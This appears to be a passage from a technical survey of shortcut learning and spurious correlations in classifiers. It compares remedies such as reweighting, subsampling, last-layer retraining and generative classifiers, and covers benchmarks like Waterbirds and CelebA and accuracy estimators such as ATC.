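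Nagarajan and colleagues then drew a biased training set with 581 people for whom the shortcut agreed with the label and 10 for whom it did not. The shortcut's share of the norm rose to 0.12. Test accuracy was 99.5% where the shortcut and label agreed and 57.2% where they did not. The biased set was about half the size of the original, but the high accuracy on the majority group suggests that the smaller sample was not the main problem.

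The two-feature model gives little reason to expect such a large loss, since with ten minority examples it predicts any errors in only about 8% of training sets. With 20 features, ten examples cover many directions poorly, which may be why the geometric skew persists. The result also supports the earlier point that a modest weight on the shortcut can cause many errors when there are many features.

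The test for statistical skew used two training sets of 500 examples, each with the same number of distinct people in both groups. Duplicates raised the majority share to 75% in one set and 85% in the other. A linear classifier was trained with the logistic loss for up to 10,000 passes through the data, far longer than it needed to classify the training set perfectly. The shortcut's share of the norm fell slowly towards a value close to zero, and it fell more slowly with the larger majority. This experiment checks the effect of longer training, which the image experiments do not, but only for a linear classifier.

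The notebook that Nagarajan and colleagues released with their paper runs only the experiments on the obesity data. Anyone who wants to repeat the image experiments has to rebuild them from the descriptions in the appendix.

### A gap without known shortcuts

In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) tested whether the skews fully explain why networks do worse on the target than on the source. If they do, a network trained on data without spurious correlations should do equally well on both. The researchers built a dataset without any of the sources of spurious correlation between interpretable factors they could think of, but their classifiers were still less accurate on the target.

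This is consistent with the theorems of Nagarajan and colleagues, which show that linear classifiers fail on easy-to-learn tasks only when the skews are present. But it is evidence against extending that conclusion to networks and more realistic images, and against the view that careful data augmentation and class balancing are enough to close the gap.

One possible cause of the gap is a correlation between features that have no simple description. In the experiment with cats and dogs, for example, color was independent of the label, and the spurious feature was a pattern in the difference between two channels. Lynch and colleagues removed correlations between interpretable factors, but that might not remove a correlation of this kind.

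The target images may instead be harder or less familiar for reasons unrelated to a shortcut, like the pictures from the dusty country. Predictions based on the source's group accuracies would then be too optimistic.

### Shortcuts already present in the training data

Nagarajan and colleagues write that testing their ideas on natural shortcuts would be valuable, but that they lacked suitable data. Measuring a geometric skew requires removing the shortcut and calculating the norm without it, which is easy when the shortcut is an added number or a colored line. In realistic datasets that combine several kinds of images, such as PACS and VLCS, they say it is unclear what the spurious feature is.

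Planted shortcuts are also simpler than most natural ones. The colored lines are always in the same place, take only a few values and are independent of the rest of the photograph once the class is known. A natural background varies from picture to picture and may depend on the animal's pose or size. The losses of 12 or 20 points therefore show that networks can fail in these ways, but they are not estimates of the loss from a natural shortcut. Group labels can also be incomplete in natural data. *Avoiding Spurious Correlations*, a 2021 follow-up co-written by Nagarajan, finds that the groups recorded in standard benchmarks do not fully capture their spurious correlations.

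Altering only the test images and leaving the training set unchanged keeps an experiment closer to natural data. *A Whac a Mole Dilemma* (2023) does this for ImageNet, where models have learned to associate a watermark with the class "carton". Adding a transparent watermark to the test images lowered accuracy by an average of 10.7 percentage points across models. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%. The models tested included large foundation models, so reliance on the watermark extends beyond small networks like those in the 2020 experiments.

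Here the models learned the shortcut from existing data, so the result is more relevant to practice than one obtained with a planted line. But the researchers did not control how often the watermark occurred in training, so the result cannot show how reliance on it depends on p. Some of the loss may also occur because the watermark partly covers the object.

The same paper introduces UrbanCars, a dataset with two planted shortcuts, the background and an object that appears alongside the car. Researchers can use it to study how networks learn several shortcuts at once and how remedies affect reliance on them. Studying shortcuts together matters because a remedy for one may increase reliance on another, as happened in the linear model of Khani and Liang.

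## Trials of remedies that the models suggest

Both skews come from the training set, so changing the training set in a known way tests the theory as well as a remedy. The equation for the spurious weight under exponential loss shows which skew each change affects. Nagarajan and colleagues assume that the majority and minority groups contain the same distribution of animals. Without this assumption, each group has its own average of exp(−y·w_inv·x_inv), A_maj or A_min, and the gradient on w_sp is zero when

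w_sp·B = ½·ln(p/(1 − p)) + ½·ln(A_maj/A_min).

The term with p is the statistical skew, which stays constant during training. The term with the averages is the geometric skew. It is positive when the majority group has examples nearer the boundary, and it grows with w_inv. In the sample whose nearest examples lie at 0.1 and 0.9, it grows roughly as 0.4·w_inv, which matches the max-margin solution of β = 0.4.

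### What each remedy should do

**Reweighting** the groups equally sets p to one half, which removes the statistical term but leaves the geometric one. Duplicating minority examples has the same effect. In that sample, β starts at about 1.4 and falls towards 0.4 under ordinary training, while under reweighted training it starts at zero and rises towards 0.4. A reweighted classifier should therefore do best early in training and end up misclassifying a third of the minority group.

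**Subsampling** the majority group removes the statistical term and usually shrinks the geometric one, because the nearest remaining majority example lies farther from the boundary. With three minority examples and a very large majority, the max-margin classifier had a 47% chance of making minority errors. Cutting the majority to three examples lowers that chance to 20% but makes errors in the majority group equally likely.

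**New minority examples** reduce both terms without this drawback. Increasing their number from three to ten lowers the chance of errors from 47% to 8%.

**Longer training** makes the constant statistical term less important as w_inv grows, but it does not remove the geometric term. If the groups have already been reweighted, longer training can only do harm in this model.

Nagarajan and colleagues propose three remedies in an appendix but report no trials of them. One is to oversample the minority group to counter the statistical skew. Another, for when group labels are missing, is weight decay, a penalty on the squared norm of the weights that is known to speed up convergence to the max-margin classifier.

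However, a fixed penalty leaves some reliance on the spurious feature, which disappears only if the penalty shrinks towards zero. On the four-point dataset with p = 0.9, adding ½λ‖w‖² to the exponential loss gives a final β of 0.27 for λ = 0.01 and 0.14 for λ = 0.0001. Stopping at t = 100 and t = 10,000 without a penalty gives similar values, so a fixed penalty acts like early stopping.

They propose a balanced margin to counter the geometric skew. This method multiplies the minority group's scores by a small constant c before maximizing the smallest score. In the sample above, c = 1/9 (the ratio of the two norms) gives exactly β = 0. A smaller c makes β slightly negative, but never below −0.1, so it causes no errors. The method requires group labels.

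### Reweighting in long training runs

*What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (Byrd and Lipton, 2018) tests whether weights on the loss still matter after long training. Byrd and Lipton trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weight ratios from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many images the network classified as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the weights had no clear relation to the predictions.

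A language model that classified pairs of sentences behaved similarly, but its predictions took over 100 passes through the training data to settle. Practitioners usually train such a model for three or four passes, so the effect of reweighting can last through an ordinary training run.

Weight decay preserved part of the effect of weighting the training examples, while dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not. This fits the theory, since only weight decay penalizes the large network weights that training needs to approach the max-margin solution. The theory does not explain why the example weights continued to matter in a ResNet with batch normalization, which rescales the signals between layers, but stopped mattering without it.

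Removing examples of one class changed the final predictions, and reweighting did not correct the resulting imbalance. These experiments support the prediction that reweighting changes the path of training more than its end point. But they used class weights and had no planted shortcut, so they did not measure reliance on one. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) later gave a formal account, in terms of margins and gradient descent, of how the effect of reweighting fades during training.

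### Reweighting compared with subsampling

Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021) compared subsampling and reweighting by group in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*. In a linear simulation with p = 0.9 and 1,200 noise features, subsampling led the classifier to use the invariant feature. Reweighting did too, but only with early stopping, as the theory predicts.

They then fine-tuned pretrained networks on Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets, MultiNLI (relations between sentences) and CivilComments (toxic comments). For each method, they tried 50 settings and used a validation set with group labels to choose the best setting and stopping time. The last column shows how much average worst-group accuracy fell when they allowed only weak weight decay and no early stopping. Group DRO, the method of Sagawa and colleagues, keeps shifting weight to the groups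 with the highest loss.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Average of four datasets | Loss with weak regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 85.5% | 79.7% | 73.5% | 9.4 points |
| Reweighted classes | 86.1% | 82.9% | 76.2% | 6.5 points |
| Reweighted groups | 87.6% | 84.3% | 78.4% | 12.0 points |
| Subsampled groups | 89.1% | 85.6% | 78.8% | 1.5 points |
| Group DRO | 87.1% | 86.9% | 80.5% | 10.3 points |

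The last column is the best evidence here for the predicted difference, that reweighting needs early stopping or strong weight decay while subsampling hardly does. On Waterbirds, the best reweighted network stopped training after three passes through the data, and the best subsampled one after about 175.

Idrissi and colleagues also suggest that early-stopped reweighting resembles subsampling, because training covers only part of the majority before it stops. They estimate that three passes cover 44% of CelebA's majority images. But if each pass draws as many images as the training set contains, one pass covers 44%. Three passes would then cover over 80% of the two largest groups, and the resemblance would be weaker than they suggest.

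ERM also lost accuracy without regularization. Statistical skew alone does not predict this loss, since longer training should reduce reliance on the spurious feature. Memorizing the minority examples could explain it. ERM's 85.5% on Waterbirds is also far above the 60.0% that Sagawa and colleagues measured after fitting nearly every training image, so much of a remedy's apparent benefit can depend on how carefully researchers tune the baseline.

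*Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) learns a weight for each example and finds that the better models do not necessarily give all groups equal total weight. One possible reason, from the balance equation, is that when A_maj is larger than A_min, the minority needs more than half of the total weight to keep w_sp at zero.

Label noise also limits reweighting. If p = 0.95 and 5% of the labels are flipped at random, half of the examples whose background disagrees with their label are mislabelled majority examples. Giving more weight to all the examples that disagree therefore also gives more weight to wrong labels. *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) reports that the gains from reweighting or retraining shrink substantially when noise affects the whole training process, and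 shrink further when it is concentrated in minority groups. However, the documentation of the software library *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) describes resampling and reweighting as competitive on common imbalanced benchmarks.

### Retraining the last layer

The last layer of a network is a linear classifier on features that the earlier layers learned. If those features represent the animal well, changing the last layer should be enough to reduce reliance on the background. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) tested this on versions of Waterbirds with different correlations. They measured worst-group accuracy on the usual test images and on birds against a plain gray background.

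| Training images | Usual test images | Gray background |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches 50% of birds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches 95% of birds | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches 100% of birds | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Gray background only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network that saw no minority examples could recognize birds in images without the background. The network in the last row was trained on Waterbirds images with plain gray backgrounds, so it could not have learned the spurious correlation from them, yet its worst-group accuracy on the usual images was only 75.2%. Some errors on minority images may therefore come from backgrounds that distract the network rather than from a learned correlation.

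Kirichenko and colleagues proposed Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which trains a network with ERM and then retrains only its last layer on a small, group-balanced dataset. Balancing the groups removes the statistical skew. Using held-out images also matters, because the network may already have memorized the minority images in its training set. They found that reusing the training data gave clearly worse results.

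These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which could explain why they recognized birds so well, but experiments without pretraining gave similar results. In images that combined a simple digit with a harder picture, a new linear classifier could usually recover the harder feature from the network's last layer, even when the network itself had a worst-group accuracy of zero. The exception was the hardest case, a perfectly predictive digit paired with a photograph of a car or truck. Outside that case, extreme simplicity bias describes the features a network uses to make predictions better than it describes the features it learns.

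Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining can help even when the held-out set is unbalanced, in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. Their evidence pointed mainly to better group balance in the held-out set, which supports the explanation based on group proportions. They had first suspected instead that retraining counteracts neural collapse, in which the features of each class gather around a single point late in training.

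In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied DFR to medical data, outside the standard benchmarks. They found that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

### Finding the minority without group labels

Balancing groups usually requires someone to label the background of each image, but the theory suggests that the mistakes of a classifier stopped early in training could replace those labels. In the running example with unlimited data, a classifier stopped at t = 1 gets every minority example wrong and every majority example right, so its mistakes identify the minority exactly. By t = 100 it misclassifies only 12% of the minority, so its mistakes are far less useful.

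Just Train Twice, a method from 2021, trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with more weight on the examples the first misclassified. Automatic Feature Reweighting (AFR) retrains a network's last layer on held-out examples, with more weight on those where the original network gave the correct label a low probability. In *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024) compare these methods with their own, EVaLS, taking some of the results from earlier papers.

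| Method | Use of group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | 66.4% | 47.4% |
| Just Train Twice | Choosing settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| AFR | Choosing settings | 90.4% | 82.0% |
| EVaLS | None | 88.4% | 85.3% |
| DFR | Retraining and choosing settings | 92.9% | 88.3% |

EVaLS retrains the last layer on equal numbers of high-loss and low-loss examples from each class. To choose settings, it splits a validation set into subsets using the original network's predictions and checks the lowest subset accuracy. Its results support the prediction that errors and high losses identify minority examples. But in the trials by Idrissi and colleagues, Just Train Twice scored 85.6% on Waterbirds and 75.6% on CelebA, no better overall than their carefully tuned ERM. Choosing settings by average accuracy instead of worst-group accuracy also lowered their methods' scores by 10 to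 24 points.

Methods that need no group labels have an advantage when a shortcut is unlabelled. Ghaznavi and colleagues built images with two shortcuts and gave DFR group labels for only one. When the other shortcut had a 95% correlation with the class label, DFR's worst-group accuracy was 34.55% lower than with group labels for both. EVaLS, which needs no group labels, did better than DFR did with labels for one shortcut.

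Recent work looks for other signs of minority membership. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves that, in a toy model, margin growth always slows during training for majority examples but can speed up for some minority examples. *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* (2026) instead uses a signal from the end of training. Rebalancing with this signal raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3% to 80.8%, even though the signal flagged about twice as many images as the minority contained. That result comes from a single run on one dataset.

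### Generative classifiers

All the remedies above keep the usual training objective, which rewards a network for predicting the label from the input. Once the network can label most examples correctly from the background, their losses are small and training on them does little to make it learn more about the animal. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) test a different objective in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*. A generative classifier learns how likely each input is for a given label, p(x|y), and chooses the label with the highest p(x|y)·p(y). It has to model the whole picture, so modeling the background well is not enough to minimize its loss.

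For images, they trained diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture. To classify an image, they added noise to it 100 times, had the model remove the noise under each possible label, and chose the label with the smallest error. For text, they trained a language model with the label at the start of each passage and chose the label that made the passage most likely.

They compared this approach with ERM, Just Train Twice and two other methods on five benchmarks. In the table, "Target" means worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments. For Camelyon, which contains tissue images, it means accuracy on images from a new hospital. For FMoW, which contains satellite images, it means accuracy on the worst region in a later period.

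| Benchmark | Source, ERM | Source, generative | Target, ERM | Target, best rival | Target, generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.8% | 96.8% | 32.2% | 32.9% | 79.4% |
| CelebA | 92.4% | 91.2% | 50.5% | 68.9% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon | 95.2% | 98.3% | 78.3% | 78.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW | 51.1% | 62.8% | 27.5% | 31.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments | 90.6% | 79.8% | 53.3% | 58.1% | 61.4% |

The generative classifier had the highest target accuracy on every benchmark, though it led by only half a point on CelebA. The rival methods were trained from scratch, without group labels for training or choosing settings. This makes the comparison relevant when the shortcut is unknown, but it also explains the very low baselines. With pretraining and group labels, subsampling reached 89.1% on Waterbirds and DFR reached 92.9%, so the study does not show that generative classifiers are better than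 balancing when group labels are available.

#### Possible explanations for the gains

Gradient measurements on CivilComments support the proposed mechanism. In the ordinary classifier, the majority group's gradients vanished quickly, while the minority group's started high and then decayed. In the generative classifier, gradients stayed similar for both groups and rose slightly.

Li and colleagues also tested whether modelling the text helps by itself. With the same architecture, predicting the label gave a worst-group accuracy of 35.7%, and adding the task of predicting the text without the label gave 35.4%. Predicting the text given the label gave 61.4%, but overall accuracy fell from 91.4% to 79.8%. About 89% of the comments are not toxic, so a classifier that calls more comments toxic could also raise worst-group accuracy while lowering overall accuracy.

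Model size is a less likely explanation. The diffusion model has about 15 times as many parameters as a ResNet-50, but larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds. Pretraining may matter more, because the diffusion models worked on images compressed by a pretrained encoder. Replacing it with a simple encoder fitted to each dataset lowered worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 79.4% to 61.7%. That was still well above the competing methods, and the simple encoder did better than the pretrained one on CelebA and Camelyon.

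When target accuracy was plotted against source accuracy on Waterbirds and FMoW, the generative classifiers lay on the same line as the ordinary ones, but higher up. Lowering β in the two-feature model also moves a classifier up such a line, so this result is consistent with the generative classifiers relying less on the shortcut but does not show that they do. On CelebA and CivilComments, they lay above the ordinary classifiers' line. Camelyon and part of the FMoW shift involve new domains, which the theory of the two skews does not cover.

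#### The linear version

Li and colleagues compare linear discriminant analysis (LDA), a generative method, with logistic regression in a toy model that has a Gaussian invariant feature, a background that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and many noise features. LDA fits a Gaussian to each class, using the same covariance for every class. When the invariant feature had a standard deviation of σ = 0.15, LDA put almost no weight on the background after 16 training examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, LDA did worse than logistic regression on both the source and target distributions.

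The calculation for unlimited data explains this reversal. LDA divides the difference between the class means of each feature by the feature's variance within a class, which gives

β = σ²·(2p − 1) / (4p(1 − p)).

At p = 0.9, LDA's β is 0.05 when σ = 0.15 but 0.80 when σ = 0.6. At σ = 0.6, the most accurate classifier for the source has β ≈ 0.40 and gets 84% of the minority right, compared with 63% for LDA. The scale of the background, B, does not affect LDA's β, but a large B makes a max-margin classifier rely more on the shortcut.

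Depending on B and the noise, either logistic regression or LDA could perform better on both source and target. In another region of the settings, logistic regression performed better on the source and LDA on the target. Li and colleagues assign each of the five benchmarks to a region based on its results, so this part of the analysis organizes the findings but does not predict them.

Modelling the input does not guarantee robustness if the model is wrong. In the running example, LDA with unlimited data gives β ≈ 0.27 and misclassifies 19% of the minority, as squared loss does, while the max-margin classifier makes no errors. LDA assumes that the distances are Gaussian, but they are uniform. A generative classifier that modelled them as uniform would also make no errors, because no camel has a positive x_inv. Diffusion models can represent far more distributions than LDA can, but Li and colleagues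 say that classifying images with them takes an impractical amount of computation.

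## Measurements on benchmark datasets

In the two-feature model, a classifier with a positive β makes errors only on the minority group, so its target error is a fixed multiple of its source error. To test this on real images, one can train many ordinary networks on the same data and measure each one's accuracy on both groups.

### Majority and minority accuracy in 500 networks

Liang and colleagues trained 500 networks on each of six datasets, using every combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. In the main experiments, all the networks started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. Three of the datasets have a spurious correlation:

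- In MetaShift, 88% of the cats are indoors and 88% of the dogs are outdoors.
- In a version of Waterbirds, 80% of the birds of each kind have the matching background.
- In a subset of CIFAR-10, the task is to tell things that travel by air from things that travel by land. Planes make up 90% of the air images (the rest are birds), and horses make up 90% of the land images (the rest are cars).

The other three datasets include some images of a less common kind, such as cartoons among photographs, and the kind of image is unrelated to the label. Liang and colleagues calculate overall accuracies from group accuracies using a source mix of 90:10 and a target mix of 50:50, although the larger group makes up between 67% and 90% of each of these three training sets.

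Plotting each network's minority accuracy against its majority accuracy gave a curve, which the researchers call a moon shape. On the datasets with a spurious correlation, minority accuracy fell as majority accuracy rose over part of the curve, and both rose together over the rest. If all errors lay in the minority group, the points would instead form a vertical line at 100% majority accuracy.

The networks depart from the toy model's line because they also make errors on the majority group, for instance when an animal is blurred or half hidden. A small extension of the model reproduces the curve. Suppose the animal adds u to the score on the correct side, the background adds v for majority examples and subtracts v for minority ones, and the rest of the picture adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Then

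majority accuracy = Φ(u + v), minority accuracy = Φ(u − v),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table shows four hypothetical networks, ordered from worst to best.

| u | v | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Source accuracy (p = 0.9) | Target accuracy (p' = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 84.1% | 27.4% | 78.5% | 55.8% |
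| 0.8 | 1.2 | 97.7% | 34.5% | 91.4% | 66.1% |
| 2.0 | 1.2 | 99.9% | 78.8% | 97.8% | 89.4% |

On a probit scale, these points would form a straight line if the ratio of v to u were the same for every network. Liang and colleagues found that a probit scale straightened the plots for the datasets without a spurious correlation but not for those with one. Under this model, the networks trained with a spurious correlation differ in how much they rely on the background relative to the animal.

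Unfinished training is a plausible cause of the curve, since some networks may have trained for longer than others. The curve also appeared among networks with the same number of passes through the data, but this does not rule out the explanation. The learning rates differ by a factor of 100 and the batch sizes by a factor of 16, so the number of steps times the step size can still differ by a factor of 1,600.

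The curve also appeared for networks trained from scratch and for three other training methods, including Group DRO. It appeared in a dataset with equal numbers of cartoons, photographs and sketches, so it does not require groups of unequal size.

#### The strength of the correlation

A controlled experiment varied the correlation in the CIFAR-10 subset. Every training set had 10,000 images, 5,000 with each label, and 6,000 of the images were vehicles and 4,000 were animals. The sets differed only in how the vehicles and animals were divided between the labels. The plot curved more as the correlation got stronger.

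This is good evidence that the correlation affects the shape of the curve. It is less clear that the curve measures reliance on the shortcut, because Liang and colleagues define the majority in more than one way. The 90:10 mix fits groups defined by whether the context agrees with the label, but in the appendix and the controlled experiment the majority is one context, such as "indoors" or "vehicle".

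In the two-feature model with equal numbers of cows and camels, a classifier without an offset is equally accurate on grass and on sand, however much it relies on the background. A gap in accuracy between two contexts must then have another cause. For example, vehicles may be easier to recognize than animals, or the network may be biased toward one label.

Liang and colleagues offer a theorem to explain the gap between contexts. Let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of the two classes that fall in the majority context. Then

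gap = [P(class 1)·P(class 0) / (P(majority)·P(minority))] · |π₁ − π₀| · |accuracy on class 1 − accuracy on class 0|.

The proof assumes that, given the class, the image is independent of the context. A photograph that shows its background violates this assumption, so the theorem leaves out the way a network could use the shortcut. The shares in the formula also describe the evaluation data, which the controlled experiment kept fixed. The theorem therefore does not explain why a stronger correlation in the training data bends the curve.

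Their simulation is closer to the toy models because it defines the groups by agreement with the label. They trained logistic regression on 3,000 examples with noisy core features and less noisy spurious ones. The same curve appeared, and it bent more as the majority share rose from 0.5 to 0.9. After training converged, accuracy was 100% on both groups. At least some of the runs used 100 core features, in which case no classifier could average more than 84% over the two groups on new data, so the converged results may have been measured on the training data.

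### Four kinds of subpopulation shift

A spurious correlation is only one of the ways in which groups can differ between source and target. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, distinguish four types of shift, using "attribute" for a property such as the background:

- *Spurious correlation*: an attribute predicts the label in the training data but not in the test data.
- *Attribute imbalance*: some attributes are rare in training, whatever the label, as when few pictures show animals at night.
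- *Class imbalance*: some labels are rare in training.
- *Attribute generalization*: the test data contain attributes that never occur in training, such as animals in snow.

They derive these types by splitting the probability of a label into three factors:

P(y | x) = [P(x_core | y) / P(x_core)] · [P(a | y, x_core) / P(a | x_core)] · P(y).

Here x_core is the invariant features and a is the attributes. The middle factor measures how much the attribute tells us about the label beyond what the invariant features do. If the cow is completely hidden and the background is grass, with p = 0.9, the factor is 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, so the background makes "cow" more likely.

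Yang and colleagues define a spurious correlation as one where this factor is far above 1 in training. On an easy-to-learn task the factor is always 1, because the animal determines the label and the background adds no information about it. Their framework therefore covers reliance on a spurious feature when the cause is a noisy invariant feature. It does not cover the geometric and statistical skews, which come from how training finds a classifier rather than from the label probabilities.

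One measure of the correlation's strength is the mutual information between attribute and label, scaled so that 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one. It is 0.53 for the running example with p = 0.9. From the training counts, it is about 0.67 for Waterbirds and about 0.10 for CelebA. The CelebA value is low because dark-haired people are split almost evenly between men and women.

#### Which shifts the remedies help with

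Yang and colleagues compared 20 training methods on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays, training more than 10,000 networks. For each method they tried 16 random settings, then repeated the best one with three random seeds. In the main comparison, the methods ran without group labels, so those that normally balance groups balanced classes instead.

The methods improved worst-group accuracy under spurious correlation and class imbalance, but only slightly under attribute imbalance and not at all under attribute generalization. A further experiment balanced the data separately for the network's feature extractor and its final classifier. The table gives the average change in worst-group accuracy compared with ERM, in percentage points.

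| Dominant type of shift | Balanced feature extractor | Balanced classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalization | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The gain of 8.1 points agrees with the results from retraining the last layer, which suggest that networks trained with ERM often learn the invariant features but give them too little weight. The small gain under attribute imbalance suggests that this does not hold for every shift.

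Some of the gain on datasets with spurious correlations may come from correcting class imbalance. Waterbirds and CelebA have both problems, and Deep Feature Reweighting raised worst-group accuracy from 69.1% to 89.0% on Waterbirds and from 57.6% to 73.7% on CelebA. MetaShift has a spurious correlation but no marked class imbalance, and the same method changed its worst-group accuracy from 82.1% to 81.4%. The toy model predicts this, since balancing classes changes nothing when they are already equally common. But one dataset is weak evidence, and ERM's higher worst-group accuracy on MetaShift left less room for improvement.

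When settings were chosen without group labels, picking the network with the best accuracy on its worse class lowered worst-group accuracy by an average of only 1.8 points, compared with picking by worst-group accuracy itself. Picking by overall accuracy lowered it by 15.0 points. MetaShift also helps to explain this difference. In the two-feature model, both classes have the same accuracy, so the two criteria should pick the same classifier. On MetaShift they were almost equally good, with losses of 1.5 and 1.9 points. On CelebA, where blond people are a small class, the losses were 5.0 and 18.6 points.

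Yang and colleagues found that classifiers with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have higher accuracy on a group-balanced test set but lower precision on the class where precision was lowest. Precision for a class is the share of a classifier's predictions of that class that are right. Suppose 15% of people are blond. A classifier that recognizes 85% of them and calls 2% of the others blond has a precision of 88% for that class. If it answers "blond" more often, so that it recognizes 95% of blond people but also mislabels 5% of the others, its precision falls to 77%.

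### Estimates of accuracy without target labels

Garg and colleagues tested ATC on real data as well as on the toy model. Four of their benchmarks group ImageNet's categories into broader classes. The source contains some subcategories of each class, such as certain breeds of dog, and the target may contain others. The table gives the average difference, in percentage points, between estimated and true accuracy after they rescaled the confidences using source data.

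| Benchmark | ATC, known subpopulations | ATC, new subpopulations | Difference of confidences, new subpopulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 21.2 |
| Entity-30 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 25.4 |
| Living-17 | 4.2 | 11.4 | 25.7 |
| Nonliving-26 | 10.3 | 18.3 | 29.3 |

ATC was the most accurate method on new subpopulations in all four benchmarks, but an error of 18 points is too large for most uses. On CivilComments, its average error was 7.1 points, compared with 10.8 for the next best method.

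These measurements do not test the theorem about ATC, which requires the distribution within each group to stay the same. New subpopulations break that condition, as the dusty pictures do in the toy model, so larger errors are expected. The targets with known subpopulations also include corrupted or newly collected images, so they do not isolate a change in group proportions either.

#### Failure on the worst groups

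*ODP-Bench* comes closer to the theorem's setting, because three of its 29 targets consist of a single group that is rare in the source. Yu and colleagues used 642 waterbirds on land, 180 blond men from CelebA and 661 chest X-rays of ill women from CheXpert. For each target, they trained 30 networks and used rank correlation to measure how well an estimator ordered them, where 1 means a perfect order and 0 means no relation.

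| Target | ATC | Difference of confidences | Agreement between models | Confidence optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corrupted images | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| NICO++ (new backgrounds) | 0.97 | 0.74 | 0.93 | 0.84 |
| CivilComments, whole test set | 0.81 | −0.10 | 0.82 | −0.35 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.47 | −0.96 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.16 | −0.92 |
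| CheXpert, worst group | 0.05 | −0.75 | −0.53 | −0.79 |

None of the ten estimators had a correlation above 0.7 with more than one of the three worst-group targets. These correlations are uncertain because, with 30 unrelated networks, chance alone would produce correlations with a standard deviation of about 0.19. The variation may be larger here, since the 30 networks come from only two architectures, each with three kinds of pretrained weights and five random seeds. ATC's results on Waterbirds and CheXpert are therefore compatible with no relation.

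A rank correlation measures how well an estimator orders the networks by accuracy, not how large its errors are on average. An estimator that overstated every network's accuracy by 20 points would still score 1. If all the networks were about equally accurate, small errors could change their order enough to bring the score near 0.

The values for confidence optimal transport are strongly negative because the method assumes that labels are as frequent in the target as in the source, where about 23% of the birds are waterbirds. If every bird in the target is a waterbird, a network that confidently recognizes all of them gets an estimated error of about 77%, while one that misses half of them gets about 27%. The better network therefore gets the higher estimated error, whether or not it uses the background.

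Agreement between models is also unreliable here because networks that rely on the same shortcut agree on the same wrong answers, as in the two-feature model. Liang and colleagues found that agreement-based estimates of accuracy were consistently too high on their datasets with spurious correlations, but matched true accuracy almost perfectly without such correlations.

#### Which assumption of the ATC theorem fails

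In the toy model, ATC would rank every classifier correctly on such a target, because the theorem covers both p' = 0 and changes in the proportion of cows to camels. At least one of the theorem's assumptions must therefore fail on the real datasets.

One of them is symmetry between the classes. ERM need not treat the classes alike when they are unequal in size, and in Waterbirds and CelebA the worst group belongs to the rarer class. In the running example, a small offset changes the classifier's error on camels on grass but not ATC's estimate of that error, so ATC cannot rank classifiers that differ only in such an offset.

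Having only one label in the target does not seem to be enough to cause the failure. When Yu and colleagues tested single classes of PACS, a dataset of images in different styles, ATC's rank correlation stayed between 0.74 and 0.88. They conclude that the spurious correlation plays a key role, but PACS and the three benchmarks where ATC failed also differ in other ways, including the kind of shift.

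The assumption that the majority group has no errors also fails. If blond men were the worst group for the CelebA network of Sagawa and colleagues, as they usually are, they accounted for only about a tenth of its errors. ATC sets its threshold to match the overall error rate on the source, so people outside the worst group would largely determine it. The threshold may therefore flag the wrong share of blond men.

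The third possibility is that the classes overlap, so no classifier can separate them using the invariant feature alone. We can see this effect in the earlier model with a noisy invariant feature, where x_inv has mean y and standard deviation σ, by using the best classifier for the source at p = 0.9. A larger σ represents a network whose features show the animal less clearly. The best classifier has no offset at any σ, so symmetry holds.

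| σ | β | Source accuracy | True minority error | ATC estimate of minority error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.27 | 98.8% | 7.3% | 6.0% |
| 0.7 | 0.54 | 96.2% | 25.5% | 18.5% |
| 1.0 | 1.10 | 93.0% | 53.9% | 32.8% |
| 1.4 | 2.15 | 91.0% | 79.5% | 38.3% |
| 2.0 | 4.39 | 90.1% | 95.5% | 32.5% |

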